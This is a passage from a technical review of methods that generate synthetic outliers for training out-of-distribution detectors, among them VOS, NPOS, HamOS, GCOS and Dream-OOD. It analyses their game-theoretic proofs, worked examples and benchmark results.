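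An earlier theorem in the same paper states that, for any detector, the best generator's samples score at least as high on average as the real outliers. This follows because a generator that can produce any distribution could copy the outliers. It could also copy the ID data, so its samples score at least as high on average as the ID data too. The theorem therefore does not show that the samples are OOD, since a badly trained detector could give its highest scores to normal images.

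### A gap in the proof

The proof of the main theorem starts with the optimal detector, for which the generator will find an input with the maximum score, $1-1/K$. It then treats the generator's term as a constant and optimises the detector on the other two terms. But the generator's term is not constant, because the detector moves first and can reduce the generator's gain by lowering the detector's maximum score.

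The correction is short. Suppose that the ID data and the real outliers do not overlap and that both players can be any functions. Let $t$ be the detector's highest score. The generator places every sample where the score is $t$, and the detector does best by giving ID data a score of 0 and real outliers a score of $t$. The objective becomes

$$(\beta_z-\beta_{\text{OoD}})\,t,\qquad 0\le t\le 1-\tfrac1K.$$

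The detector minimises this, so the result depends on which weight is larger:

- If $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ is larger than $\beta_z$, the best $t$ is the maximum. The detector in the theorem is then correct.
- If the weights are equal, every $t$ is equally good, including zero.
- If $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ is smaller than $\beta_z$, the best $t$ is zero, so the detector is fully confident about every input and rejects nothing.

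The theorem requires a condition on the weights that it does not state. Song and colleagues' image experiments satisfy this condition, with $\beta_{\text{OoD}}=0.1$ and $\beta_z=0.001$, but their second two-dimensional simulation does not. In that simulation, the ideal solution of the game as printed would accept every input, while the detector they show rejects some.

The assumption that the ID data and outliers do not overlap also matters. Song and colleagues defend it by arguing that OOD detection would be meaningless for an input that belonged to both. If they did overlap, the detector's best confidence at a point with one correct class, ID density $a$ and outlier density $o$ would be $a/(\beta_{\text{OoD}}\,o)$, limited to between $1/K$ and 1. This would strongly favour the ID data. With $\beta_{\text{OoD}}=0.1$, the detector would stay fully confident until outliers were ten times as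 dense as ID data.

### Why exploration is not part of the equilibrium

A saddle point is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player wants to move. At a point with no ID data, the detector's loss contains the score multiplied by

$$\beta_z\,p_G(x)-\beta_{\text{OoD}}\,p_{\text{OoD}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{OoD}}$ is the density of the real training outliers. If this is positive, the detector lowers the score to zero, and the generator leaves for a higher-scoring place. When $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ is larger than $\beta_z$, a saddle point therefore requires

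$$\beta_z\,p_G(x)\le\beta_{\text{OoD}}\,p_{\text{OoD}}(x)$$

everywhere. Where there are no real outliers, the right-hand side is zero, so the generator can have no samples there. All its samples have to lie among the outliers that the developer already supplied.

The generator can therefore explore beyond the known outliers, which is the main purpose of SEE-OoD, only during training. If the game settled completely, the generator would have stopped exploring, and nothing would keep the detector's scores high in the regions the generator had visited.

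The generator need not cover all the known outliers, either. With the image weights, its density can be up to 100 times that of the real outliers, so all its samples can be copies of 1% of them. If there are only eight training outliers, every sample can be a copy of the same one. Equal weights prevent this, because $p_G$ cannot then exceed $p_{\text{OoD}}$ anywhere, and since both integrate to one, they must be equal. But equal weights also leave $t$ free, so the detector may be useless.

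When $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ is smaller than $\beta_z$, the inequality reverses. The generator's density must be at least $\beta_{\text{OoD}}/\beta_z$ times the density of real outliers wherever they occur, which keeps the detector from raising scores there. The generator can put its remaining samples anywhere, even on the ID data.

With the opposite sign on the generated samples, as in the paper's prose, the detector and the generator are both trained to raise those samples' scores. Any $p_G$ that lies off the ID data is then part of an equilibrium, because the detector gives its samples the maximum score and the generator cannot raise it further. The generator can still explore, but the objective does not determine where it ends up, so its samples may stay wherever they first left the data. It could even occupy a small part of the ID data, up to 1/8,000 of it with eight classes and $\beta_z=0.001$,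 by concentrating its samples there so densely that the detector no longer learns to classify those inputs.

### How far the samples lie from the data

Song and colleagues also prove that optimal generated samples never overlap the ID data, and they say earlier generators lack this guarantee. This is true of Lee and colleagues' generator, which places some of its samples on the ID data for any finite $\beta c$.

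The proof assumes that the detector is $\alpha$-Lipschitz, which means its vector of class probabilities changes by at most $\alpha$ per unit of distance between inputs. Overlap is impossible even without this limit, since one input cannot have both the score 0 and the score $1-1/K$. Song and colleagues use the limit to compare the two scores and obtain a minimum distance of $(1-1/K)/\alpha$.

Comparing the full probability vectors gives a larger distance. One vector has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and the other has $1/K$ everywhere. The distance between them is

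$$\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^2+(K-1)\frac1{K^2}}=\sqrt{1-\frac1K},$$

so every optimal sample lies at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-1/K}}{\alpha}$$

from every ID input. With two classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the minimum distance rises from 5.0 to 7.1 units. With ten classes the gain is smaller, from 9.0 to 9.5.

The detector also has to separate the ID classes, which limits how small $\alpha$ can be and therefore how wide a margin it can guarantee. Fully confident outputs for two different classes are $\sqrt2$ apart, so ID inputs from different classes must be at least $\sqrt2/\alpha$ apart, or 14.1 units at $\alpha=0.1$. If the closest two inputs from different classes are only 5 units apart, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.28, and with ten classes the guaranteed margin is at most 3.4 units. This limit rises slightly with more classes but never exceeds about 71% of the distance between those two inputs.

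The real outliers must also be at least the same margin away from the ID data. If one is too close to an ID input, the detector in the theorem cannot be $\alpha$-Lipschitz, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The margin is only a minimum distance, and it doesn't limit how far samples can be from the data.

### Comparison of the games

The table assumes that the players are unrestricted and that the distributions are known exactly. The rows for Song and colleagues describe their game as printed in the paper and also assume that the real outliers do not overlap the ID data.

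| Game | Condition | Unique | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic GAN | adversary commits first | $p_G=p_{\text{in}}$; $D=1/2$ on the data | maps $G$; $D$ off the data |
| Yin and colleagues, maximin | adversary can reach every input | $D=1/2$ on the data | outliers anywhere that $D=1/2$; $D\le1/2$ off the data |
| El-Yaniv and Nisenson | any attack allowed | rejection rate $\delta$ on the data | rejection rates from $\delta$ to 1 elsewhere |
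| Lee and colleagues, fixed classifier | $\beta c\le\log 2$ | $p_G=p_{\text{in}}$ | maps $G$; $D$ off the data |
| Lee and colleagues, fixed classifier | $\beta c>\log 2$ | share $1/(e^{\beta c}-1)$ on the data | position of the other samples among zero-KL points |
| Wasserstein term, fixed classifier | one cheapest destination for almost every data point | $p_G$ | maps $G$ |
| Song and colleagues | $\beta_{\text{OoD}}>\beta_z$ | detector on ID data and real outliers | $p_G$ with $\beta_zp_G\le\beta_{\text{OoD}}p_{\text{OoD}}$; detector elsewhere |
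| Song and colleagues | $\beta_{\text{OoD}}=\beta_z$ | $p_G=p_{\text{OoD}}$ | common score $t$ of the real outliers; scores up to $t$ elsewhere |
| Song and colleagues | $\beta_{\text{OoD}}<\beta_z$ | score 0 for every input | $p_G$ with $\beta_zp_G\ge\beta_{\text{OoD}}p_{\text{OoD}}$ off the ID data |

The solutions in this list can be unique without being useful. The classic GAN and the low-$\beta$ version of Lee and colleagues' game each have a unique optimal distribution, but its samples are useless as outliers. The optimal score in the last row is also unique, but it rejects nothing. The Wasserstein version comes closest to a unique and useful solution, but it depends on a classifier that already has low confidence where it should.

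### What finite data and real networks change

With a finite training set, the optimal solutions are even less constrained on new inputs. An unrestricted detector can memorise its training images, giving full confidence on each ID image and equal class probabilities on each outlier. Almost every test image differs from all the training images, so the loss does not determine the detector's output on it, which depends instead on how the network generalises.

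A Lipschitz limit restricts the scores of images near the training data. Suppose an ideal SEE-OoD detector has eight classes and $\alpha=0.1$. A test image 2 units from a training outlier scores at least $0.875-0.2=0.675$, and one 2 units from an ID training image scores at most 0.2. An image more than about 14.1 units from every training image could get any score from 0 to 0.875, because no two outputs are more than $\sqrt2$ apart and the limit therefore doesn't constrain the score at that distance.

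Finite data also affect whether SEE-OoD's saddle points exist. A generator network is continuous, so it maps the connected space of noise vectors to a connected set of images. At a saddle point with $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ above $\beta_z$, every image in this set must be a training outlier. Separate images form a connected set only if there is just one, so the generator would have to output the same outlier for all noise vectors. With the image weights, the saddle-point condition allows this only if there are at most 100 training outliers. With more, an unrestricted detector and a continuous generator have no saddle point. Limiting how fast the detector's score can change between nearby images may help, because images close to each outlier then also score high, and the generator can produce those too.

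Song and colleagues' third theorem concerns finite samples. Let $w$ be the number of weights in the detector and $m$ the number of samples from each source. For each of the three loss terms, suppose that the loss lies between $l$ and $u$ and changes by at most $L_\phi$ per unit change in the detector's output. Suppose also that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the weights. If

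$$m\ge \frac{C\,w\,(u-l)^2\log(LL_\phi w/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

for all three terms, where $C$ is a constant, then with probability at least $1-e^{-w}$ the lowest loss that a detector can reach on the samples is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest it can reach on the true distributions. A corollary extends this to all the generators that appear during training, provided that the logarithm of their number is at most $w$.

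The corollary compares loss values for each generator but does not show that the generators approach an optimal one, although Song and colleagues present it as a guarantee that training can reach the optimal solutions. Very different detectors can also have similar losses. With eight classes and the image weights, the ideal detector and one that accepts every input differ in loss by only $0.099\times0.875\approx0.087$. If $\epsilon$ is larger than about half of this, the detector that accepts every input could have the lower loss on the training samples.

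The assumptions of the two theorems also conflict. The bound requires the classification loss to be limited. Bounded weights and inputs can ensure this, and Song and colleagues assume bounded weights. But the logits are then bounded too, so softmax can never give a class a probability of exactly 1, as the optimal detector requires. Such a network can at best approximate the solution. Song and colleagues describe the optimum as attainable in over-parameterised settings and offer the results as intuition about the game's dynamics.

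Barnett notes that the uniqueness and convexity results for the classic GAN have no equivalent when both players are networks. The outlier games have the same problem, and their objectives also have flat regions. In those regions training has no gradient to follow, so the initial weights, step sizes and stopping time help determine which of the optimal solutions it reaches.

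## Can useful outliers be generated without an adversary?

Outliers can be generated without an adversary by modelling where the ID data lie and then sampling where they are rare. Vernekar and colleagues' autoencoder works this way. Nothing competes with the detector, so there is no saddle point to find and the order of play does not matter. The sampling rule determines the outlier density $q$, and the ideal binary detector is still $p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}}+q)$. Whether the detector is useful depends on where the rule puts the outliers.

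Many of these methods generate feature vectors instead of images. A trained classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to far fewer features, in which the classes are already well separated, so it is easier to tell where the data are sparse.

### Sampling the tails of a Gaussian

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced virtual outlier synthesis, the method on which most later ones build. They designed it for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. For a classifier, the box is the whole image. Each training step has four parts:

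1. Store the features $h_i$ of recent ID samples, taken from the network's second-to-last layer, with 1,000 samples per class.
2. Compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\mu_k)(h_i-\mu_k)^\top.$$

3. For each class, draw 10,000 vectors from the Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and keep the one with the lowest density.
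4. Pass these outliers through the last layer to get their logits, and update the network on the loss described below.

Suppose there are two features, and class A has four samples at $(\pm0.5,\pm2)$. Class B has the same pattern shifted two units to the right. The means are $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the shared covariance has variances of 0.25 and 4 with no correlation. The density of a vector $(a,b)$ under class A's Gaussian is then

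$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(4a^2+b^2/4)/2}.$$

With three draws for class A instead of 10,000, the choice might look like this:

| Draw | Distance from the mean | Density |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\,1)$ | 1.1 | 0.085 |
| $(0,\,4)$ | 4.0 | 0.022 |
| $(1.5,\,0)$ | 1.5 | 0.002 |

VOS keeps $(1.5,0)$. The point $(0,4)$ is much further from the mean, but the class varies a lot in that direction.

In the example, the outlier for class A is only 0.5 units from the centre of class B, where it would train the detector to reject normal data. VOS does not prevent this because it compares each draw only with the Gaussian it came from. The risk is small when the classes are far apart.

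Keeping the least likely draw also has less effect when the feature space has many dimensions. In two dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 draws typically lies about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean, more than three times as far as the median draw. In 512 dimensions, it lies about 25.3 standard deviations away, only 12% further than an ordinary draw, which lies at about 22.6. If the Gaussian fits, VOS's outliers are therefore only slightly further from the mean than ordinary ID features.

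### The energy-based loss

VOS trains the detector on the energy $E$, which is low for familiar inputs. A small network $\phi$ turns the energy into a probability that the input is ID:

$$P_{\text{in}}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}.$$

Training adds the binary loss, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary classification loss. $P_{\text{in}}$ is the detector's output in the binary loss and the score at test time. A simplified version of the loss printed in the paper rewards the opposite behaviour, apparently by mistake, but the loss used in training has the right signs.

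An ID sample with logits of 6 and 0 has an energy of −6.00, and an outlier with logits of 1 and 0.5 has an energy of −1.47. With $\phi(E)=E+4$, the ID sample gets a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, and the outlier gets a probability of 0.07 and a loss of 0.08. In practice $\phi$ is learned, so the developer does not have to choose the two energy levels that the energy margin loss requires.

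Du and colleagues tested other losses on the same outliers. They used everyday objects from the PASCAL VOC dataset as the ID data and objects from MS-COCO as the OOD data. FPR95 was 47.5% for VOS, 49.8% for the energy margin loss, and 65.3% when the outliers formed an extra class, as Vernekar and colleagues recommend.

On the same test, a plain detector with the energy score had an FPR95 of 56.9%, and Lee and colleagues' GAN had 60.9%. Training on real outliers still worked slightly better than VOS, with an AUROC of 90.2% versus 88.7%.

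A further comparison kept the loss fixed and changed only the outliers. Adding noise to ID features gave an AUROC of 68.0%, and noise trained to push the features away from the data gave 66.7%. Pure Gaussian noise in feature space, without any model of the classes, gave 86.0%. The plain energy score gave 83.7%, so pure Gaussian noise achieved nearly half of VOS's improvement over it.

### Outliers without a Gaussian

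Real features need not follow a Gaussian. If a class's features form a ring, the fitted Gaussian is densest at the empty centre, so VOS treats the hole as the most typical place of all. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, avoid this by measuring distances to the data directly. Their method, NPOS, scales every feature vector to length one and then takes four steps:

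1. For each ID vector, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the ID vectors.
2. Select the vectors with the largest distances as boundary points.
3. Draw several candidates from a small Gaussian centred on each boundary point.
4. From each group of candidates, keep the one with the largest $k$-th-neighbour distance to the ID data.

Suppose the ID features lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 on a line, with $k=2$ and no scaling. The boundary point is 7, because its second-nearest neighbour is 5 units away and every other point's is within 2 units. If the candidates around it are 6.5, 7.8 and 8.1, their second-neighbour distances are 3.5, 4.8 and 5.1, so the method keeps 8.1.

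The theory behind NPOS defines the outlier distribution $q$ as the ID density restricted to its sparsest part and rescaled to integrate to one. If that part holds 5% of the ID data, $q=20\,p_{\text{in}}$ there and zero elsewhere. The ideal binary detector then outputs 1 on the densest 95% of the ID data and $1/21\approx0.05$ on the sparsest 5%. By design, it rejects the rarest ID data, which fits a threshold that accepts 95% of ID samples. The theory does not determine the detector's output outside the support of the ID data. The small Gaussians in step 3 reach somewhat beyond the data, but only near the boundary points.

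In theory, NPOS accepts a candidate only if its estimated ID density is below a threshold. The practical version keeps the candidate with the lowest estimated density in each group, even if that density is high. *OVOR* (2024), which applies NPOS to models that learn new classes over time, points out that some outliers can therefore lie among the training samples. The energies of these outliers are very far from the loss's target for outliers, so the least reliable outliers can have a large effect on the loss.

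Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. Averaged over four OOD datasets, FPR95 was 41.9% for ordinary fine-tuning scored by the largest softmax probability, 19.2% for VOS and 5.8% for NPOS. NPOS also uses a classification loss that pulls each class into a tight cluster. With this loss, VOS's FPR95 was 15.1%, so replacing only the VOS outliers with NPOS outliers lowered it by 9.3 points.

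The advantage depends on the tight clusters. With the usual classification loss, NPOS had 17.9%, barely better than the original VOS. The advantage also shrank on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, where NPOS had an FPR95 of 37.9% and the improved VOS 41.3%. Both had an AUROC of 91.2%.

### Sampling between classes

NPOS's outliers all lie close to a few boundary points, so they can lack variety. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) introduces HamOS, which generates chains of outliers that start between classes and move outwards. HamOS also scales feature vectors to length one, which places them on a sphere.

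For a pair of neighbouring classes $u$ and $v$, let $d_u(z)$ and $d_v(z)$ be the distances from a point $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in each class. HamOS measures how outlying the point is by the average of the two distances, and defines a potential energy

$$U(z)=-\log\frac{d_u(z)+d_v(z)}{2}.$$

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the point as a ball on a landscape whose height is $U$, so the low ground is far from both classes. The chain starts at the midpoint between the two class centres, projected onto the sphere. In each round, the algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for several small steps, and accepts or rejects the new position. The pushes move the chain much further than adding noise around a fixed point would, and most new positions are accepted. HamOS collects the positions from successive rounds as outliers.

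The potential does not stop a chain from entering a third class, so the method adds a margin. It rejects a new position if the estimated ID density there is more than $e^\delta$ times the density at the starting point, or about 10% higher with $\delta=0.1$. Because this limit is relative, a chain can still stay inside a third class if the midpoint between the two classes falls there, since the density at the start is already high.

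If the chains ran long enough, they would visit points in proportion to their average distance from the two classes, so the outliers would not concentrate between the classes. Suppose two tight classes lie 60 degrees apart on the sphere. The midpoint is 0.52 units from each class and the point opposite it is 1.93 units from each, so a converged chain would visit the far side almost four times as densely as the midpoint. Li and Zhang do not need the chains to converge, and in practice the starting points, step size and number of rounds largely determine where the outliers lie.

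HamOS trains on these outliers with a loss meant to make the model treat them as unlikely to belong to any class. The printed formula is the loss Hendrycks and colleagues use to encourage uniform class probabilities, but with the opposite sign, probably by mistake, so it favours confident outputs.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, HamOS had an average FPR95 of 10.5% over five OOD datasets, compared with 14.4% for NPOS and 42.4% for VOS. VOS's figure varied by 21 points between runs. Li and Zhang report a 27% relative improvement over NPOS, which is 3.9 points in absolute terms.

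CIDER is a more informative baseline because it uses no outliers and HamOS includes its loss for forming tight clusters. HamOS improved on CIDER by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet with 1,000 classes. NPOS did worse than CIDER on the two larger tasks, so some of the success of feature-space methods probably comes from better features rather than the outliers.

### Controlling the distance from the data

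*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS) separates the choice of direction from the choice of distance. For each class, it finds the directions in which the features vary most and sets aside enough of them to explain at least 90% of the variance. It then places outliers along the remaining directions, at

$$z=\mu_k\pm\alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a direction in which the class varies little. The idea resembles Vernekar and colleagues' steps off the image manifold, but in feature space.

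To choose $\alpha$, the method first measures how unusual held-out ID samples are by their squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the sum of the squared deviations in each direction, each divided by the variance in that direction. It then finds the values of $\alpha$ that match the 95th and 99th percentiles of these distances and draws $\alpha$ uniformly between them. This is meant to exclude outliers that are too easy or that overlap the data.

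In the example with classes A and B, the second feature explains 94% of the variance, so outliers lie along the first. If the data follow the Gaussian, the two percentiles are 5.99 and 9.21. Solving $4\alpha^2=5.99$ and $4\alpha^2=9.21$ places the outliers between 1.22 and 1.52 units from the mean. VOS's least likely draw in the same direction would typically be about 2.15 units away. Neither method would avoid class B, centred at 2, because GCOS, like VOS, sets the distance from one class at a time.

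The same rule has a different effect when there are many features. An ordinary vector with 512 features gets its Mahalanobis distance from small deviations in every direction. An outlier that deviates in only one direction has to be about 24 standard deviations out to reach the 95th percentile of distance. Its total distance is then no greater than that of a rare ID vector, but no ID vector deviates that far in a single direction. The outlier might therefore be easy to detect, despite the limit on distance.

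The training loss asks for a gap between the energies of ID samples and outliers. The size of the gap adapts to the spread of energies in each batch. (The printed energy lacks a minus sign, apparently by another slip.)

The tests use OOD data that closely resemble the ID data: digits in unexpected colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial parts and retinas with other diseases. The average AUROC was 93.5% for GCOS, 86.2% for VOS and 84.6% for a network trained without outliers. VOS lowered the network's AUROC on industrial parts from 94.9% to 80.4%.

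Some baselines in this comparison look unreliable. On dog breeds, the network trained without outliers had an AUROC of 88.4% with the energy score, while the largest-logit baseline had 58.4%. With ten classes, the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log 10\approx2.3$, so the two scores should usually rank images similarly if they are computed from the same network. The two figures may therefore come from different networks. The dog test also had only 100 ID images, so GCOS's FPR95 of 0% there is less precise than it looks.

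### From feature vectors to pictures

A feature vector far from the data may not correspond to any possible image, and nobody can look at it to check. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, turn such vectors into photographs with Stable Diffusion, which normally draws whatever a text prompt describes. A text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors, and the method, Dream-OOD, replaces the vector for the class name:

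1. Train an image encoder so that each ID image's features point in the same direction as the text vector for its class name.
2. Use NPOS's sampling rule to choose new vectors near the edges of the resulting clusters.
3. Put each new vector into the prompt in place of the class name, after rescaling it to the usual length, and let Stable Diffusion draw the image.
4. Train a classifier on ID data and these images with VOS's energy-based loss.

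The sampling rule keeps the outliers away from the ID classes, and the variance of its small Gaussians controls how far away they are. In Du and colleagues' examples, pictures generated from "jellyfish" or "ladybug" become gradually less recognisable as the variance rises. When the variance was too large, the images were too different from the ID data to help. Averaging the text vectors of two ID classes often produced pictures that still belonged to one of those classes.

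A more obvious way to make outliers is to prompt Stable Diffusion with the names of other classes. Du and colleagues tried this with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data, using the names of the other 900 classes, and got an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the same approach gave an FPR95 of 49.9%, compared with 40.3% for Dream-OOD. Adding random noise to the class-name vectors gave 45.3%, so choosing the vectors carefully helped, but less than the comparison with class names suggests.

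Two later methods change how the vectors are moved away from the ID data. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), NCIS (2024) models the curved shape of each class in the diffusion model's embedding space instead of using simple noise. BOOD (2025) moves the features of ID images across the decision boundary and decodes them into images. In the GCOS paper's four tests, NCIS had an average AUROC of 92.0%, compared with 85.8% for Dream-OOD. NCIS also beat GCOS on industrial parts, with an FPR95 of 3.1% against 23.1%.

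### Objects in street scenes

Whole-image outliers are of limited use to a driving system because an unfamiliar object usually appears among familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* describes SynOE-OD, which inserts unusual objects into real street scenes. ChatGPT lists objects that would be out of place there, including animals and household items. Stable Diffusion then replaces an existing object with one from the list or adds one to an empty stretch of road.

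The word list is what determines the outlier distribution here, but the image generator does not always follow it. Asked to turn a car into a penguin, it may draw another car, and training would then teach the detector that cars are unknown objects. SynOE-OD therefore checks each edit with Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in text:

- If it finds the penguin, the method labels it as OOD and draws a tighter box around it.
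- If it finds a car, the method restores the original picture and label.
- If it finds neither, the method discards the box.

After these checks, the dataset had 11% fewer OOD objects than attempted edits. In the paper's results, the accuracy of the boxes and labels mattered more than the number of outliers or the kinds of objects they showed.

Painting outliers into the picture also teaches a detector to find unfamiliar objects, which VOS cannot do. VOS's feature vectors teach a detector how to judge an object after it has drawn a box around it, but many detectors treat unfamiliar objects as background and never draw the box. On RoadObstacle, a test with small obstacles on roads, a detector trained only on ID data found 25.5% of the unknown objects, one trained with VOS found 2.9%, and one trained with SynOE-OD found 85.2%. Average precision, which also penalises false alarms and badly placed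 boxes, was 11.3%, 1.4% and 47.6% respectively. With SynOE-OD, the score for familiar objects fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%.

RoadAnomaly, a set of more varied images from the web, was harder. SynOE-OD found 57.3% of the unknown objects there, while the ID-only detector found 60.9% but had more than five times as many false alarms. According to the paper, crowded scenes may be part of the difficulty, since some test images show flocks of sheep and each training image contains at most three outliers.

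### Outliers written by a language model

For text, a prompt can replace the sampling rule. Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a large language model to generate substitutes for OOD text, then trained classifiers on them for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. The outlier distribution depends on the prompt and the language model, and the method doesn't measure how far a generated text lies from the ID data. The paper reports much lower false positive rates than earlier methods across nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The rate was zero on some pairs, but this was not typical.

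### When a generated outlier is really ID

Every method in this section can produce some outliers that belong to the ID data, and these do more harm when they are concentrated in one class than when they are spread like the ID data. Suppose 20% of the outliers are really ID. If they are spread like the ID data, the ideal binary detector outputs $1/1.2\approx0.83$ on all ID inputs instead of 1, and these inputs still rank above everything else. If they all belong to one of ten equally common classes, that class makes up 10% of the ID data and 20% of the outliers, so the detector outputs only $0.1/0.3\approx0.33$ on it.

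SynOE-OD tries to filter out the mistakes. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, instead change what the detector learns from them. In their method, ATOL, a generator makes "auxiliary ID" and "auxiliary OOD" images for an auxiliary detection task, drawing them from two non-overlapping regions of its latent space. The detector learns to separate these two sets, so a generated image that happens to look like a real ID class is not mislabeled within the auxiliary task.

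A second part of the training connects this task to the real one by matching the features of real ID data to those of the auxiliary ID images. If they match well, the detector should accept real ID data for the same reason it accepts auxiliary ID images. ATOL can therefore work even if some auxiliary outliers are not true outliers, provided that the two generated sets stay separate once they become images and the features match well.

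### Features or images?

Generating outliers as feature vectors takes much less computation than generating them as images. Tao and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 100 ImageNet classes took 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 with VOS. Dream-OOD generated 100,000 images with a large diffusion model before training the final classifier. However, those images can be reused, while feature outliers must be regenerated as the network changes.

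Image outliers also train more of the network. VOS's outliers enter at the last layer, so they cannot directly train the earlier layers to extract better features from unfamiliar images. Image outliers pass through every layer, as test images will. People can also inspect them and notice when a supposed outlier is really a car.

Du and colleagues compared both kinds of outlier using the same network architecture, trained without CLIP. The table shows FPR95 in percent (lower is better). The averages cover four OOD datasets for ImageNet-100 and five for CIFAR-100. "GAN" is Lee and colleagues' method.

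| Outliers | ImageNet-100: places | ImageNet-100: textures | ImageNet-100: average | CIFAR-100: places | CIFAR-100: house numbers | CIFAR-100: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 50.8 | 63.8 | 48.7 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 80.2 |
| GAN (images) | 83.2 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| VOS (features) | 47.6 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 84.6 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| NPOS (features) | 59.7 | 9.0 | 44.0 | 79.1 | 11.1 | 46.7 |
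| Dream-OOD (images) | 39.9 | 54.0 | 38.8 | 70.9 | 58.8 | 40.3 |

Dream-OOD has the best averages, but NPOS is far better on textures and house numbers. Realistic synthetic images seem to help most in detecting outliers that are also realistic scenes. The GAN's poor results suggest that generating outliers as images is not enough of an advantage by itself, and that the quality of the generator matters a great deal.

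NPOS's average FPR95 of 44.0% on ImageNet-100 is also much higher than the 5.8% it reached with CLIP. The tests may not use the same 100 classes, but most of the gap probably comes from the pretrained network, since CLIP had an FPR95 of 24.7% in Tao and colleagues' test even without fine-tuning. Feature-space methods can work without a pretrained model, but their best results rely on one.

Dream-OOD depends on outside knowledge by design, although Du and colleagues describe it as using only ID data and class names. Its image generator, Stable Diffusion, learned from five billion captioned images, which probably include many scenes and objects like those in the test sets. VOS and NPOS used no such data in the comparison above. SynOE-OD relies on even more outside knowledge, since it combines ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion, Grounding DINO and a pretrained object detector.

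This matters most in specialised fields, where real outliers are scarce and a general image generator may have had little training data on the subject. In the retina test of *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Dream-OOD raised AUROC from 69.7% to 73.4% but also raised FPR95 from 81.5% to 89.0%. GCOS, which uses only the classifier's own features, had an AUROC of 79.2% and an FPR95 of 73.0%, meaning it still accepted nearly three quarters of the retinas with unfamiliar diseases.

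## How well do synthetic outliers work in independent tests?

Most published results for synthetic outliers come from the researchers who invented the methods and also chose the baselines, settings and test images. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares methods under a common setup. It is not fully independent, since two of its authors, Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li, also developed VOS, which samples outliers from the tails of a Gaussian. But the benchmark's results are not favorable to VOS, which makes them more credible.

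### Three kinds of training on one benchmark

For the three smaller tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method and averaged the results. They used different classes for the training, validation and test outliers. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the real training outliers came from 597 other ImageNet classes. For ImageNet-200, they came from the 800 ImageNet classes it leaves out.

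The table gives AUROC in percent for near-OOD and far-OOD data, followed by accuracy at classifying ID images.

| Training outliers | Method | CIFAR-10: near / far / accuracy | CIFAR-100: near / far / accuracy | ImageNet-200: near / far / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Largest softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 / 95.1 | 80.3 / 77.8 / 77.3 | 83.3 / 90.1 / 86.4 |
| None | Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 / 95.1 | 80.9 / 79.8 / 77.3 | 82.5 / 90.9 / 86.4 |
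| Synthetic | VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 / 94.3 | 80.9 / 81.3 / 77.2 | 82.5 / 91.0 / 86.2 |
| Real | Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 / 94.6 | 88.3 / 81.4 / 76.8 | 84.8 / 89.0 / 85.8 |

VOS's synthetic outliers made almost no difference on this benchmark. VOS trains the network's energy, so the energy row is its natural baseline, and the two differ by less than half a point in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, far-OOD data on CIFAR-100, VOS scores 1.6 points higher.

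Real outliers helped much more on the small images. Compared with a plain classifier using the same score, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100, and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On ImageNet-200, it raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points but lowered far-OOD AUROC by 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that real outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers. For CIFAR, the training outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet, both come from ImageNet, although they share no classes. But outlier exposure also gained 5.3 points on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets, which include digits and textures, so the conclusion seems slightly too strong.

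NPOS, which places outliers around the sparsest ID features, had more uneven results than VOS. On ImageNet-200, it scored 94.5% on far-OOD data, 4.4 points above the plain classifier, but 79.4% on near-OOD data, 3.9 points below it. On the CIFAR near-OOD tests, it scored 1.9 points below the plain classifier for CIFAR-100 and 1.8 points above it for CIFAR-10. These results are close to the opposite of what one would expect, because outliers near the edge of the data are supposed to help most with near-OOD inputs.

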